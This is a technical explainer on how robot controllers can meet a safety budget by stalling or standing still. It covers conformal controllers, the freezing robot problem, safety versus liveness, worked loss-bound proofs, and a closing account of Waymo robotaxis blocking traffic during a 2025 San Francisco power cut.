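# Controllers that meet a safety budget by stalling or doing nothing

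## Safety budgets and the option of doing nothing

A controller is the part of a machine that turns what the machine senses into what it does next. To limit harm, engineers often give a controller a *safety budget*, which is the most safety loss it may incur, either on average per step or in total per episode (one complete attempt at the task). A delivery robot might have a budget for collisions, and a trading program a budget for money lost. Such a budget limits harm but doesn't require any useful work, so a controller can often stay within it by working very slowly or not at all.

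A wheeled robot might have to cross a busy square under a safety budget that limits contact with pedestrians. Each time step scores 1 if the robot is touching a pedestrian and 0 if not, and the average score must be at most 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, the robot may therefore be in contact with somebody for up to ten. A robot that stays parked in a quiet corner scores 0 on every step as long as nobody walks into it, so it meets the budget at least as well as any robot that crosses the square.

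In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot trying to cross a scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of recorded pedestrian movements. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. One of the comparison planners put a heavy, fixed weight on keeping away from people. It averaged 6.3 metres and never came closer than 2.27 metres, the best results in the test on every distance measure, but it got stuck far from the crowd and never reached the other side.

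### Loss, reward and budget

At each time step *t* a controller receives an observation (the robot's position, the layout of the square, forecasts of where people will walk) and picks an action. The rule that maps observations to actions is its *policy*, usually written π. The world then reveals what really happened, and two numbers score the result. The *loss* ℓ_t, which runs from 0 to 1 in the simplest treatments, measures harm. The *reward* r_t measures progress on the task. The average loss over the first *T* steps is

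(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_T) / T,

and the *target loss* ε is the level that this average should not exceed in the long run.

Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, usually puts reward and harm together in a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the action. Harm goes by the name of cost here, and the problem is to find the policy that

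maximises the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d,

where *d* is the *cost budget*.

A toy example shows what the objective and the constraint each contribute. A robot can stay put, for reward 0 and cost 0, or cross, for reward 1 and an expected cost of 0.05. With a budget of 0.1, both options satisfy the constraint, and only the objective favours crossing. With a budget of 0.02, always crossing violates the constraint, and the best policy is to cross on a random 40 percent of episodes, for an expected cost of exactly 0.02 and an expected reward of 0.4. Staying put satisfies the constraint at any budget, including zero, so the constraint never rules out inaction, and only the reward favours moving. A trained policy may not find the better option. Common training methods penalise cost using a multiplier μ, which rises when cost exceeds the budget and falls when cost is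 below it, but nothing in the constraint stops training from ending with a robot that stays put.

The other family of methods grew out of *conformal prediction*, a way of turning a model's single guesses into sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate. To forecast a pedestrian's position, for example, the method finds the distance that 90 percent of the model's past errors stay under and draws a disc of that radius around each new guess. If new cases resemble old ones, about 90 percent of the discs will contain the pedestrian. Crowds change, so that condition often fails. *Adaptive conformal inference* (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, handles this by widening the sets after a miss and narrowing them a little after a hit, so that the long-run hit rate approaches the chosen one. Lekeufack and colleagues apply the same feedback directly to decisions. Their *conformal controller*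 raises a single number, the *control variable* λ, after low loss and lowers it after high loss. A larger λ means bolder decisions.

A prediction set can meet its safety budget as trivially as a parked robot can. A set that covers the entire square always contains the pedestrian but leaves the planner nowhere to drive. Lekeufack and colleagues point out that this trivial answer is always available when the decision is a prediction set, whereas for a physical machine someone has to show that a safe decision exists.

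Usefulness enters the two frameworks in different places. In a CMDP, a robot that stays home when it could have crossed has a poor solution to the stated problem, even though it respects the budget. The conformal guarantee concerns loss alone, over the one sequence of events that actually occurred, and a robot that stays home satisfies it completely. (The feedback does push against this, since low loss makes λ rise. But a bolder setting is not yet an arrival.)

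### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists ran into the same gap decades earlier. In the 1960s Robert Floyd showed how to prove that a program gives a correct answer if it finishes. A program that loops forever meets this standard, so a separate proof of termination is needed. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) extended both ideas to programs made of several processes running at once, many of which are never supposed to finish. He called the two requirements *safety* (nothing bad happens) and *liveness* (something good eventually happens). In a later note on the paper, he said he took the words from Petri nets, a diagram language for concurrent systems, where they mean something else.

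*Defining liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave a formal definition of liveness and proved that every property of a program's behaviour is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite point, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. Once the robot has hit someone, for example, "the robot never hits anyone" is false for good. No finite stretch of behaviour can rule out a liveness property. However long the robot has waited, "the robot eventually reaches the far side" might still come true.

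Many safety properties only list states that the system must never enter. A system that starts outside those states and does not move satisfies such a property, even if it never does its job. Some safety properties do rule out doing nothing. "The robot reaches the far side within sixty seconds" is formally a safety property, because a missed deadline cannot be made up later, and a robot that stays parked violates it. Requiring only that the robot eventually reach the far side is a liveness property, and it is much weaker than the deadline, since a crossing that takes a year satisfies it.

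Applying this vocabulary to robots creates two problems. First, a halted program on an isolated computer keeps its state, but a halted robot stands in a square where everyone else keeps walking. Second, a limit on *long-run average* loss is not strictly a safety property, as a bound on every step would be. No finite run of collisions rules out meeting the limit, because enough quiet steps afterwards will bring the average back down. That makes it a liveness property, despite the name "safety budget", and a parked robot meets it whichever term is used.

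### The freezing robot problem

Robots got stuck in crowds well before anyone attached conformal guarantees to them. A line of work on robots that move among people began in the late 1990s with the tour guides RHINO, in Bonn, and MINERVA, at the Smithsonian. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every such system before 2010 forecast where people would go and then planned a path around the forecasts.

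In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) named the *freezing robot problem*. When a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as dangerous, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive moves.

The most obvious possible cause of stalling is uncertainty about where people will move. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes the usual forecasting tool, the Kalman filter, which tracks a moving object by alternating a prediction with a correction from a fresh measurement. A forecast has no future measurements to correct it, so every prediction step adds noise. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot knows a pedestrian's speed to within 0.3 metres per second. Five seconds ahead, that person could be anywhere in a band three metres long. With a handful of pedestrians, these bands would leave the robot no clear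 path across a square.

Much research therefore tried to make forecasts more precise. Some groups built better models of how individuals walk. Du Toit and Burdick artificially held the uncertainty at the level of sensor noise, reasoning that the robot would replan anyway as new data came in. Trautman grants that this works in sparse crowds but argues that it cannot work in dense ones, even with perfect forecasts.

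The argument starts from the planner's objective, which is an expected cost: the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions, averaged over the possible paths of *n* pedestrians. If the planner knew every pedestrian's true future path, it would have nothing to average over and would have to steer the robot between *n* fixed tracks. Adding people to the same floor area leaves less free room, so the minimum cost can only rise, and at some density no free route is left. Uncertainty makes this worse because it spreads each person over more of the floor. Trautman concludes that the minimum cost grows without bound. That last step depends on how the collision penalties add up, but the weaker claim, that the cost never falls as people join the crowd, is enough to show that better forecasts alone won't stop the robot from freezing.

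Yet people manage to cross crowded rooms every day because others make way for them. Friends who walk shoulder to shoulder will open a gap for someone coming towards them, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no route between them and goes round. In one cafeteria run, the robot went so far out of its way to avoid people that it hit a wall. The fixed tracks in the argument above are therefore "perfect" only in a narrow sense, because they leave out how people would respond to the robot. Trautman and Krause went further in their abstract and wrote that individual prediction and its uncertainty have little to do with the problem. This seems too strong, because uncertainty can freeze a robot in a crowd that is thin enough to cross, and reducing that uncertainty then helps.

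Their remedy was to forecast the paths of the robot and the people jointly. The model multiplies the separate forecasts by a factor that shrinks when two paths come close together, so in the most likely joint future everyone, including the robot, adjusts their path slightly. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that people will always yield to the robot because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

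In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested planners with and without a cooperation model in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, over 488 completed runs of about six metres each. A planner without the model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version. At densities near one person per square metre, that version performed about as well as a human operator with a remote control. A human minder had to stay within a few metres of the robot throughout and, as Trautman and colleagues acknowledge, probably influenced the crowd. They tried to keep conditions the same for every planner, so the comparison between planners is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

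Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) argue in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that a full stop in a packed crowd, which is what people long took freezing to mean, is only the extreme case. They cite earlier crowd experiments in which performance had already dropped threefold at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, while complete freezing set in only at 0.55. Below that density, a robot may hesitate, as when a self-driving car creeps across a junction, or make the opposite mistake and push in too fast.

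Their example has only one pedestrian. A robot and a person approach a door from opposite sides, and the door is wide enough for both. A robot that predicts first and plans second expects the person to walk straight through the middle, so it dodges unnecessarily. A robot that plans both paths together, but assumes that the person's willingness to share space never changes, expects the person to rush the gap and plans to rush it too. Both pass through smoothly only when the model lets that willingness change near the door. Sun and colleagues call this an anecdotal case study. It shows that a robot can hesitate with almost nobody around, but not how often this happens.

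### Stalling and justified waiting

A robot should sometimes stop, for example when movers are carrying a piano through the only door. *Justified waiting* means stopping when no available action would make more progress within the safety budget. *Stalling* means meeting the budget by slowing, stopping or avoiding the task when some controller that also meets the budget could make more progress. Progress here means progress over the whole episode, because standing still for ten seconds until a gap opens may be the quickest way across.

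A stalled robot and a sensibly waiting one can both log zero speed and zero loss, so the robot's own record cannot distinguish them. To tell them apart, someone has to compare the robot's controller with a different one facing the same crowd with the same budget. The comparison also depends on the information available to the other controller. If the only way through was a gap that nobody could have foreseen, missing it is poor evidence of stalling.

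The size of the budget also matters. In the toy case with a budget of 0.02, a robot that stays home on 60 percent of episodes performs as well as possible within that limit. A robot that stays home on every episode also meets the budget, but it is stalling.

Crowds make it even harder to judge whether a robot is right to stop. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot facing a row of people who stand so close together that it cannot pass between them at its minimum safe distance. Every forward velocity is then unsafe, so stopping looks justified. But if the robot has a map, it might also be able to turn back and find another way round. The robot is right to wait if the people cannot move, but it is stalling if they would step aside for a robot that edged politely towards them.

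## What a conformal controller's loss bound promises

A conformal controller has a guaranteed limit on its average loss in any crowd, however poor the robot's forecasts are. The proof is short and uses only simple algebra. It also shows why the controller normally starts moving again after a stop, and under what conditions it can stop for good.

### The update rule

Lekeufack and colleagues start from a family of decision rules, one for each value of the control variable λ. At step *t*, the rule for λ_t determines the action, and the controller receives the loss ℓ_t only afterwards.

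Many different quantities can serve as λ. In their simulated factory, λ is the speed of a conveyor belt. In their trading simulation it sets the width of a forecast interval for the next return. The program buys if the whole interval is above zero, sells short if the whole interval is below zero, and otherwise does nothing, so a wide interval usually means no trade. For the robot crossing a crowd, λ sets how heavily the planner weighs its distance from people. (For the robot, their paper uses the opposite sign to the one here.)

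After each step the controller changes λ as follows:

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t)

Here ε is the target loss, and η is the step size, a positive number that sets how strongly the controller reacts. If ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a step without loss raises λ by 0.005, and a step with the full loss of 1 lowers it by 0.095. One bad step therefore cancels 19 good ones, and λ ends up where it started if exactly one step in 20 is bad, which is the target rate.

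Reward doesn't appear anywhere in the rule.

### The eventually-safe condition

This feedback works only if caution reduces loss. If a robot bumps into people equally often at every setting, lowering λ doesn't help. Lekeufack and colleagues therefore assume that the family of decisions is *eventually safe*. This means that for some setting λ_safe, loss level ε_safe and number of steps *K*, the average loss over any *K* consecutive steps with λ at or below λ_safe is at most ε_safe, whatever happens in the world. Their theorem also requires ε_safe to be no larger than the target ε.

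The number *K* allows for machines that cannot react instantly. Suppose a robot may touch somebody once while braking, for a loss of 1, before it stops and its loss drops to 0. With a target of 0.05, a window of *K* = 20 steps is just long enough, because one contact in 20 steps averages 0.05. Earlier proofs for online conformal methods, including the one for ACI, required *K* = 1, so caution had to take effect immediately.

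*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) proves this property for a robot that steers towards its goal subject to one collision-avoidance constraint per nearby pedestrian. λ loosens or tightens those constraints, and the loss measures how much looser the robot's constraint was than the one it would have used if it had known everybody's true path. The proof shows that if the forecasting errors have some upper limit, a strict enough constraint brings this loss below any chosen level within a single step.

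Their proof assumes that some action always satisfies the constraints. In one of their tests, that assumption failed at larger step sizes because the constraints sometimes left the robot no permitted action. They suggest loosening the constraints until an action is permitted, but warn that this might affect the guarantee.

### Proving the bound

Write out the update for steps 1 to *t* and add all the lines together. Every value of λ between the first and the last appears once on each side and cancels. (Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.) What remains is

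λ_{t+1} = λ_1 + ηεt − η(ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_t),

and solving for the average loss gives

average loss = ε + (λ_1 − λ_{t+1}) / (ηt).

This equation holds exactly for any sequence of losses, without any assumption about safety. It becomes an upper limit once λ has a lower bound, because the last term is large only when λ has dropped far.

The case *K* = 1 is the easiest, and Huriot and Sibai prove their version this way. At any setting at or below λ_safe, the loss is at most ε, so the next update cannot lower λ. An update from above λ_safe can lower λ by at most η, since ε and ℓ_t both lie between 0 and 1. So if λ starts at or above λ_safe − η, it never drops below that value.

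For a general *K*, Lekeufack and colleagues show that λ never falls below λ_safe − Kη, as long as λ_1 is at least λ_safe − η. Suppose it did, and let *t* be the first step at which this happens. Since λ moves by at most η per step, at least *K* steps must have come before *t*, and λ must have been below λ_safe at each step from t − K to t − 1. By the eventually-safe condition, the average loss over those *K* steps was at most ε. The updates over those steps therefore add up to zero or more, so λ_t is at least as large as λ_{t−K}. But then λ_{t−K} was already below λ_safe − Kη, which contradicts the choice of *t*.

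Putting this floor into the equation for the average loss gives the theorem:

average loss ≤ ε + [(λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K] / t

If ε = 0.05, η = 0.1 and *K* = 20, and the robot starts with λ one unit above λ_safe, the term in square brackets is 10 + 20 = 30. The limit on the average loss is then 0.35 after 100 steps, 0.08 after 1,000 and 0.053 after 10,000. The total loss can exceed the budget by at most 30 units, however long the run lasts. If a unit is one step of contact with a pedestrian, 30 is a lot for a short trip but very little for a year of deliveries.

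The published definition covers only steps 1 to *K*, but the proof applies it to a window that can come at any point in the run. Suppose a robot's brakes work on the first step and then fail, so that every later step has a loss of 1 at any setting. With *K* = 1, this robot satisfies the definition as written, yet its average loss tends to 1. The theorem therefore needs the stronger condition that the definition holds in *every* window of *K* consecutive steps, which requires the brakes to keep working.

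The requirement on λ_1 matters less. Lekeufack and colleagues note that a controller that starts at a more cautious setting still has an average loss of at most ε plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

### Why a resting controller starts again

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the average loss, but the exact equation also shows when the average tends to the target ε. This happens if λ stays between two fixed values, because the numerator λ_1 − λ_{t+1} then stays bounded while ηt keeps growing. So if ε is positive, a controller that rests forever at zero loss cannot keep its λ within fixed limits.

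While the robot stands still without loss, λ rises by ηε at each step. Suppose the robot has stopped and λ is 0.2 below the level at which it would move. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, λ takes 40 steps to reach that level, which is four seconds at ten steps a second. The robot then moves again, whether or not anything in the square has changed. This assumes that standing still incurs no loss, which may not be true if people walk into the robot.

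Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, study the same algebra in a more general form. They consider gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves a number a small step against the slope of a loss function. With a constant step size, the average slope tends to zero if and only if the number grows more slowly than the count of steps. For a conformal controller, ℓ_t − ε takes the place of the slope. (Lekeufack and colleagues point out that their update is not, in general, gradient descent on any workable loss function, but the cancelling of terms doesn't depend on that.)

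Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a condition that keeps the number within limits: beyond some distance from zero, the slope must always push it back. For a controller, this means that very cautious settings must bring the loss below the target and very bold settings must bring it above. The first requirement is roughly the eventually-safe condition, but Lekeufack and colleagues assume nothing like the second. They were right not to, because in an empty square even the boldest robot causes no loss. There λ rises forever while the average loss stays at zero and the robot does its job well.

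A prediction set can be made never to miss by including everything, or always to miss by including nothing. This is why the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) can give a two-sided guarantee, in which the miss rate approaches the chosen rate from above or below, while the theorem for decisions gives only an upper limit.

In practice, the average loss often ends up near the target. Huriot and Sibai ran their robot through a scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset with targets of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and measured averages of −0.395, −0.187, 0.008, 0.201 and 0.401. They could set negative targets because their loss can be negative when the robot's constraint was stricter than necessary.

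Collisions followed the target much less closely, with the robot in collision for 0, 0, 4, 0 and 18 frames respectively. Tightening the target from 0.2 to 0 lengthened the trip from 18.6 to 19.2 seconds and added four frames of collision. This was a single scene, so the irregular pattern may be luck. Still, the feedback controls only the loss the designer specified, which did not directly include collisions or travel time.

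### How a controller can stop for good

A controller can still stay at zero loss forever if the target is zero, if something caps λ, or if the robot's decisions no longer respond to λ.

With a target of zero, the update becomes λ_{t+1} = λ_t − ηℓ_t, so λ can fall but never rise. Every contact makes the robot permanently more cautious, and after enough of them it may stop for good. In return, the guarantee is much stronger. If cautious settings bring the loss to zero, the total loss over the robot's life has a fixed upper limit. A very small positive target also makes the caution nearly permanent in practice. With ε = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, recovering the same 0.2 takes 20,000 steps, or about 33 minutes at ten steps a second. A robot with ten minutes to make its delivery would stay stopped for the rest of that time.

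Engineers have a good reason to cap λ. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, λ rises by 50 while a robot spends 10,000 steps in an empty building overnight. If people arrive in the morning and the robot, still at its boldest setting, is in contact with somebody on every step, λ takes about 526 steps to come back down. The average loss over the whole run is then still just under 0.05. A cap prevents this build-up and, because it only ever lowers λ, preserves the upper limit on average loss. But λ then stops rising at the cap, even if the robot has not moved yet. This does no harm if the robot works at full speed at the cap, as in the conveyor simulation, where λ is the belt speed and stays between 0 and 1. If the cap is below the level at which the robot first moves, the robot will stay parked and incur no loss.

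The last case arises when the robot does the same thing at every setting. An emergency stop may have tripped and need a person to reset it, or people may be standing too close together for any path to satisfy a separate hard rule in the planner about minimum distance. λ then climbs by ηε on every step while the robot stays still. An engineer can spot this in the log, where λ rises in a straight line while speed stays at zero, because the controller keeps selecting bolder settings but the planner cannot act on them. Whoever resets the emergency stop should also reset λ, or the robot will set off at its boldest setting.

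### Four ways to spend one budget

So an ordinary conformal controller does keep moving, at least some of the time. How much it moves is a separate matter.

Suppose that a robot's loss is 0 when it stops and averages 0.25 when it moves, and that the target is 0.05. The robot moves whenever λ is at least 0. If we treat the loss from moving as exactly 0.25, λ falls by 0.20η on each step the robot moves and rises by 0.05η on each step it stops. The robot therefore needs four steps of stopping to make up for one step of moving, so it moves on 20 percent of steps. If those are its only two options and every step looks the same, no controller can move more often in the long run without breaking the budget, so the stops are justified waiting.

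Now suppose that half the steps are quiet, with a loss of 0.02 for going, and the other half are crowded, with a loss of 0.48. The average loss for going is still 0.25, but a controller that can tell the two kinds of step apart has new options.

| Controller | Goes on quiet steps | Goes on crowded steps | Share of all steps spent moving | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet steps first, rest of the budget in crowds | 100% | 16.7% | 58.3% | 0.05 |
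| Random steps | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.05 |
| Crowded steps only | 0% | 20.8% | 10.4% | 0.05 |
| Never goes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Over 1,200 steps, the total budget is 60. Moving on all 600 quiet steps uses 12, and the remaining 48 allows movement on 100 crowded steps, for a total of 700 steps of movement. Choosing steps at random gives 240, and moving only in crowds gives 125. No controller can exceed 700, because moving on a crowded step uses as much of the budget as moving on 24 quiet ones, so giving quiet steps priority allows the most movement.

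All four controllers meet the bound. If every step of movement takes the robot equally far, three of them are stalling, including the one that moves at random, which did as well as possible when all steps looked alike.

How the designer builds the family of decisions determines which of these a conformal controller becomes. Suppose the robot forecasts the loss from going and goes if the forecast is at most λ. With accurate forecasts and a small step size, λ settles around 0.48. The robot then goes on every quiet step and on one crowded step in six, which is the best row of the table. If the forecasting model swaps quiet and crowded steps, λ settles around 0.02 instead, and the robot goes only in crowds. The update rule, the target and the theorem are the same in both cases. The guarantee covers any forecasting model, including this backwards one, so it holds whether or not the robot uses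 its budget sensibly. If λ is capped at 0.01, the robot never goes.

The step size matters too, even with perfect forecasts. If quiet and crowded steps alternate and η = 2, a single crowded crossing takes λ from 0.5 to −0.36, and the robot also stands still on the next two quiet steps, when moving would have added almost no loss. The average loss still tends to 0.05, so the robot makes up for the loss it avoids on those quiet steps with later crowded crossings.

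Requiring controllers to use their whole budget, as the two-sided guarantee for prediction sets effectively does, would rule out the parked robot. It would not determine how often a controller moves, since three of the controllers in the table use exactly the same budget and one of them moves more than five times as often as another. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for prediction sets. To cover the truth 90 percent of the time, a method can output the full set on 90 percent of steps and the empty set on the other 10 percent. This gives the right coverage on any data, but the sets are uninformative. The paper rules out such methods using regret, which compares a method with the best fixed setting in hindsight.

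Averaging over idle steps also hides how dangerous the moving steps are. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) illustrates this with a treatment policy that looks safe on average across patients but is unsafe whenever it recommends surgery. The paper's remedy is a separate guarantee for each action.

In the table, the loss averaged over moving steps alone is 0.086 for the controller that moves on quiet steps first, 0.25 for the one that moves at random and 0.48 for the one that moves only in crowds. A limit of 0.05 on this average would rule out all three and allow movement on at most 53.5 percent of steps. It would stop robots from offsetting the losses from dangerous crossings with idle time. But a robot that never moves would still meet the limit, because it has no moving steps to average.

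### No guarantee on utility

Near the end of their paper, Lekeufack and colleagues sketch a version of the controller that includes usefulness. Among all decisions whose predicted loss is at most λ_t, it picks the one with the highest predicted utility. They write that "no guarantees on utility are provided" for this version, and they leave the subject to future work. The controller in the best row of the table is an example of this version with accurate predictions. With bad predictions of utility, the robot would pick a useless decision from the permitted ones, and the bound on loss would still hold.

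Lekeufack and colleagues argue that their controllers should be more useful than the usual conformal approach, which plans a path that avoids every pedestrian's prediction set. To be valid, those sets must contain all the pedestrians at once, so a bad forecast for a cyclist on the far side of the square makes the sets grow and may block the robot, even though the cyclist was never going to come near it. A conformal controller reacts only to the loss from its own decisions. If the forecast for the cyclist was wrong but the robot stayed clear of everyone, λ rises as usual. Lekeufack and colleagues call this ability to "ignore irrelevant uncertainty" the main practical benefit of their approach.

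Calibrating decisions directly, without prediction sets, does remove one common cause of excessive caution, and that cause may well be the largest in a busy square. But the argument only shows how two methods compare, and neither method guarantees a minimum amount of movement. All four controllers in the table could come from direct calibration, and their movement ranges from 58.3 percent to none.

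Researchers who work on prediction sets usually deal with this by adding a second aim. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) aims for sets that are as small as possible, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) adds a small average set size as a goal. In *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms*, Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) prove that, when the forecasting errors are independent draws from one fixed distribution, any method with low regret has thresholds that on average approach the best one. Set size is convenient because anyone can measure it for any prediction set, whereas a robot's designer has to decide what progress means for the robot's task.

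Lekeufack and colleagues also describe a batch version of their method, which comes closer to rewarding bold action. The designer tests many settings on *n* recorded cases and keeps the boldest one that passes, meaning the largest λ whose average loss is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. If loss never falls as λ rises, and the next case resembles the recorded ones, the expected loss on that case is at most ε. This version makes a robot stand still only when bolder settings fail the test, but they can fail because there are too few recorded cases. With a target ε of 0.05 and 100 cases, the average loss must be at most 0.0405. With 19 cases the limit is zero, so only a setting with no loss in the tests can pass, and for many robots that means standing still.

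Even the boldest setting that passes may be more cautious than the guarantee requires. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives an example with two recorded cases, each either high-risk or low-risk. The controller chooses a boldness between 0 and 1 after seeing them. One valid controller chooses 0.5 after two high-risk cases, 0.6 after one of each and 0.75 after two low-risk cases. Another differs only in choosing 0.9 after two low-risk cases. Both keep the expected loss within the same limit, so the first controller's extra caution does not strengthen the guarantee.

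## When standing still is itself unsafe

The bound on average loss depends on the eventually-safe condition, which requires that cautious enough settings bring the loss down to the target. For many robots the most cautious setting means standing still, but standing still can sometimes cause harm. The controller can then exceed its budget for as long as it runs, even while the robot stays still.

### What a safe stop requires

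Stopping is safe only if the machine can stop in time, people and vehicles avoid it once it has stopped, and the place where it stops is not hazardous.

Suppose a robot travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 1.5 seconds and about 1.1 metres to stop, and a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes engage adds another 0.45 metres. It will hit somebody who steps out one metre ahead and stays there, even if λ drops to its lowest value at that instant. At 3 metres per second, the braking distance alone is 4.5 metres. So a cautious setting has to slow the robot down before anyone steps out.

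Robots also take time to slow down after a command. The planner that Huriot and Sibai tested picks a safe velocity, and a second controller accelerates or brakes the robot to reach it. Even a version that knew everyone's true future path was in collision for about a dozen video frames in one scene, which they attribute to the robot lagging behind the planner's chosen velocity. Their proof that caution takes effect within a single step is about how strict the planner's constraint is, and the robot may take longer to respond.

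The eventually-safe condition allows for such delays by averaging the loss over *K* steps. Suppose the robot may touch somebody on *m* steps while it brakes, with a loss of 1 each time, and then has a loss of *r* on every step at rest. If *r* is below the target ε, the average over *K* steps stays within the target as long as

K ≥ m(1 − r) / (ε − r).

The earlier braking example, with ε = 0.05, one step of contact and no loss at rest, gives *K* = 20. If the robot's loss at rest is 0.04, *K* rises to 96 and the theorem allows 76 more units of total loss. If its loss at rest reaches 0.05, no window is long enough.

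A stopped robot may still be hit, depending on who or what is approaching and whether they can see it. Most people will walk round it in daylight, but a cyclist at dusk may not notice a dark machine at knee height, and a rolling trolley cannot steer round it.

Whether stopping is safe depends on where the robot stops. A robot that halts in a fire exit may trap people inside without any collision. The same robot might be harmless when stopped on a wide pavement but dangerous half a minute later on a cycle path, and the theorem holds only if caution works in both places.

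### When the loss at rest exceeds the target

Suppose a robot has stopped in the narrow exit of a railway station, and hurrying commuters bump into it on one step in ten. Its loss at rest is 0.10 and its target is 0.05. If we treat the loss as exactly 0.10 on every step, the update becomes

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(0.05 − 0.10) = λ_t − 0.05η.

So λ falls by 0.05η on every step. All the lower settings also mean standing still, so the robot stays frozen and the loss stays at 0.10. After *t* steps λ has fallen by 0.05ηt, and the exact equation for the average loss gives

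average loss = 0.05 + 0.05ηt / (ηt) = 0.10.

If the robot moved before it froze, those early steps count for less the longer it stays frozen, and the average loss per step approaches 0.10. Over 10,000 frozen steps, the total loss is 1,000, twice the budget of 500.

The theorem does not apply here because the loss is 0.10 however low a designer sets λ_safe, so nothing stops λ from falling. Raising the target to 0.10 would make the theorem apply again, but only by permitting the bumps that already happen.

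This robot doesn't meet its budget, so it is not stalling in the sense defined earlier. An engineer can recognise the problem in the log, where λ trends down while speed stays at zero.

Moving might even have been safer. Suppose that moving through the exit at walking pace would give a loss of only 0.02 per step, and that the robot moves whenever λ is at least 0. A robot whose λ starts above 0 keeps moving, and its λ rises by 0.03η per step. A robot whose λ starts below 0 stands still, and its λ falls by 0.05η per step. With the same update rule, target and crowd, the first robot has an average loss of 0.02 and the second 0.10. The update rule makes the second robot more cautious after every bump, which keeps it standing still, and in this exit standing still leads to more bumps.

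The robot can also stay frozen after the danger has passed. If the rush ends after ten minutes and the loss at rest drops to zero, λ rises by 0.05η per step, as fast as it fell, so the robot stands in an empty exit for about ten more minutes. When λ returns to its starting value, the average loss over the twenty minutes is 0.05. This meets the budget, even though the robot stood still the entire time and commuters bumped into it for the first ten minutes.

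A designer could shorten the second wait by not letting λ fall below the level at which the robot stops. The robot would then set off soon after the rush, but it would no longer make up for the extra loss by waiting. If the rush came back often enough, the long-run average loss could stay above the target.

### Pedestrians who walk into a stopped robot

Lekeufack and colleagues saw collisions with a stationary robot in their crowd simulation. The robot used the rival method, which plans a path around ACI's prediction sets. After enough wrong forecasts, ACI produces an infinitely large set. No path can avoid such a set, so the robot stops.

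The paper gives two reasons why this planner could collide with people. Sometimes the sets grew too slowly for the robot to swerve in time. At other times the sets left the robot no path, so it had to stand in place, and "the pedestrians sometimes run into the robot". The paper does not report how many collisions each cause produced.

In the set-up Huriot and Sibai describe, a virtual robot was added to recorded video of real pedestrians, so the pedestrians could not step around it. The simulation shows what happens when nobody tries to avoid a stopped robot. People who could react to the robot would surely hit it less often, but the simulation provides no estimate of how often.

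In a replay like this, standing still is safe only at a spot that no recorded pedestrian crosses. The planner that got stuck far from the crowd avoided everyone by keeping its distance, and the conformal controller's cautious settings also push the robot away from people. Retreating is a better candidate for the safe action here than stopping, though a robot surrounded by recorded pedestrians may have nowhere to retreat to.

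Lekeufack and colleagues add that an earlier paper, *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023), independently observed the same issue. In its test, a simulated drone dodges a thrown frisbee. The drone replans 20 times a second and looks ten steps, or half a second, ahead.

Dixit and colleagues did report that the drone's planner sometimes had no permitted path. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of two allowed failure rates. The planner's feasibility score was 83.8 percent with an allowed rate of 2.5 percent and 80.9 percent with a rate of 5 percent. Two other ways of estimating uncertainty scored between 87.4 and 97.6 percent. They attribute the problem to sudden changes in the size of the prediction sets when the step size is too large. In both papers, growing prediction sets can leave a machine without a path, but only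 the later paper reports that people then ran into the machine.

Among cases in which the planner had a feasible plan, the drone avoided the frisbee 99.2 percent of the time at the stricter failure rate and every time at the looser one. The accompanying theorem also assumes that a feasible plan exists at every step. Dixit and colleagues suggest a backup controller for when there is none, but leave it to future work. Hovering in place would be a poor backup, because the frisbee could still hit the drone.

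They did remove one cause of blocked paths. An object can accelerate only so much in one time step, so they capped each set at the largest physically possible forecasting error instead of letting it become infinite. A capped set can still close a narrow gap, but it no longer has to cover the whole square.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many stopped and blocked traffic.

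Waymo gave its own explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a confirmation check before they cross. On that Saturday they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to worsen the existing congestion. Waymo then paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

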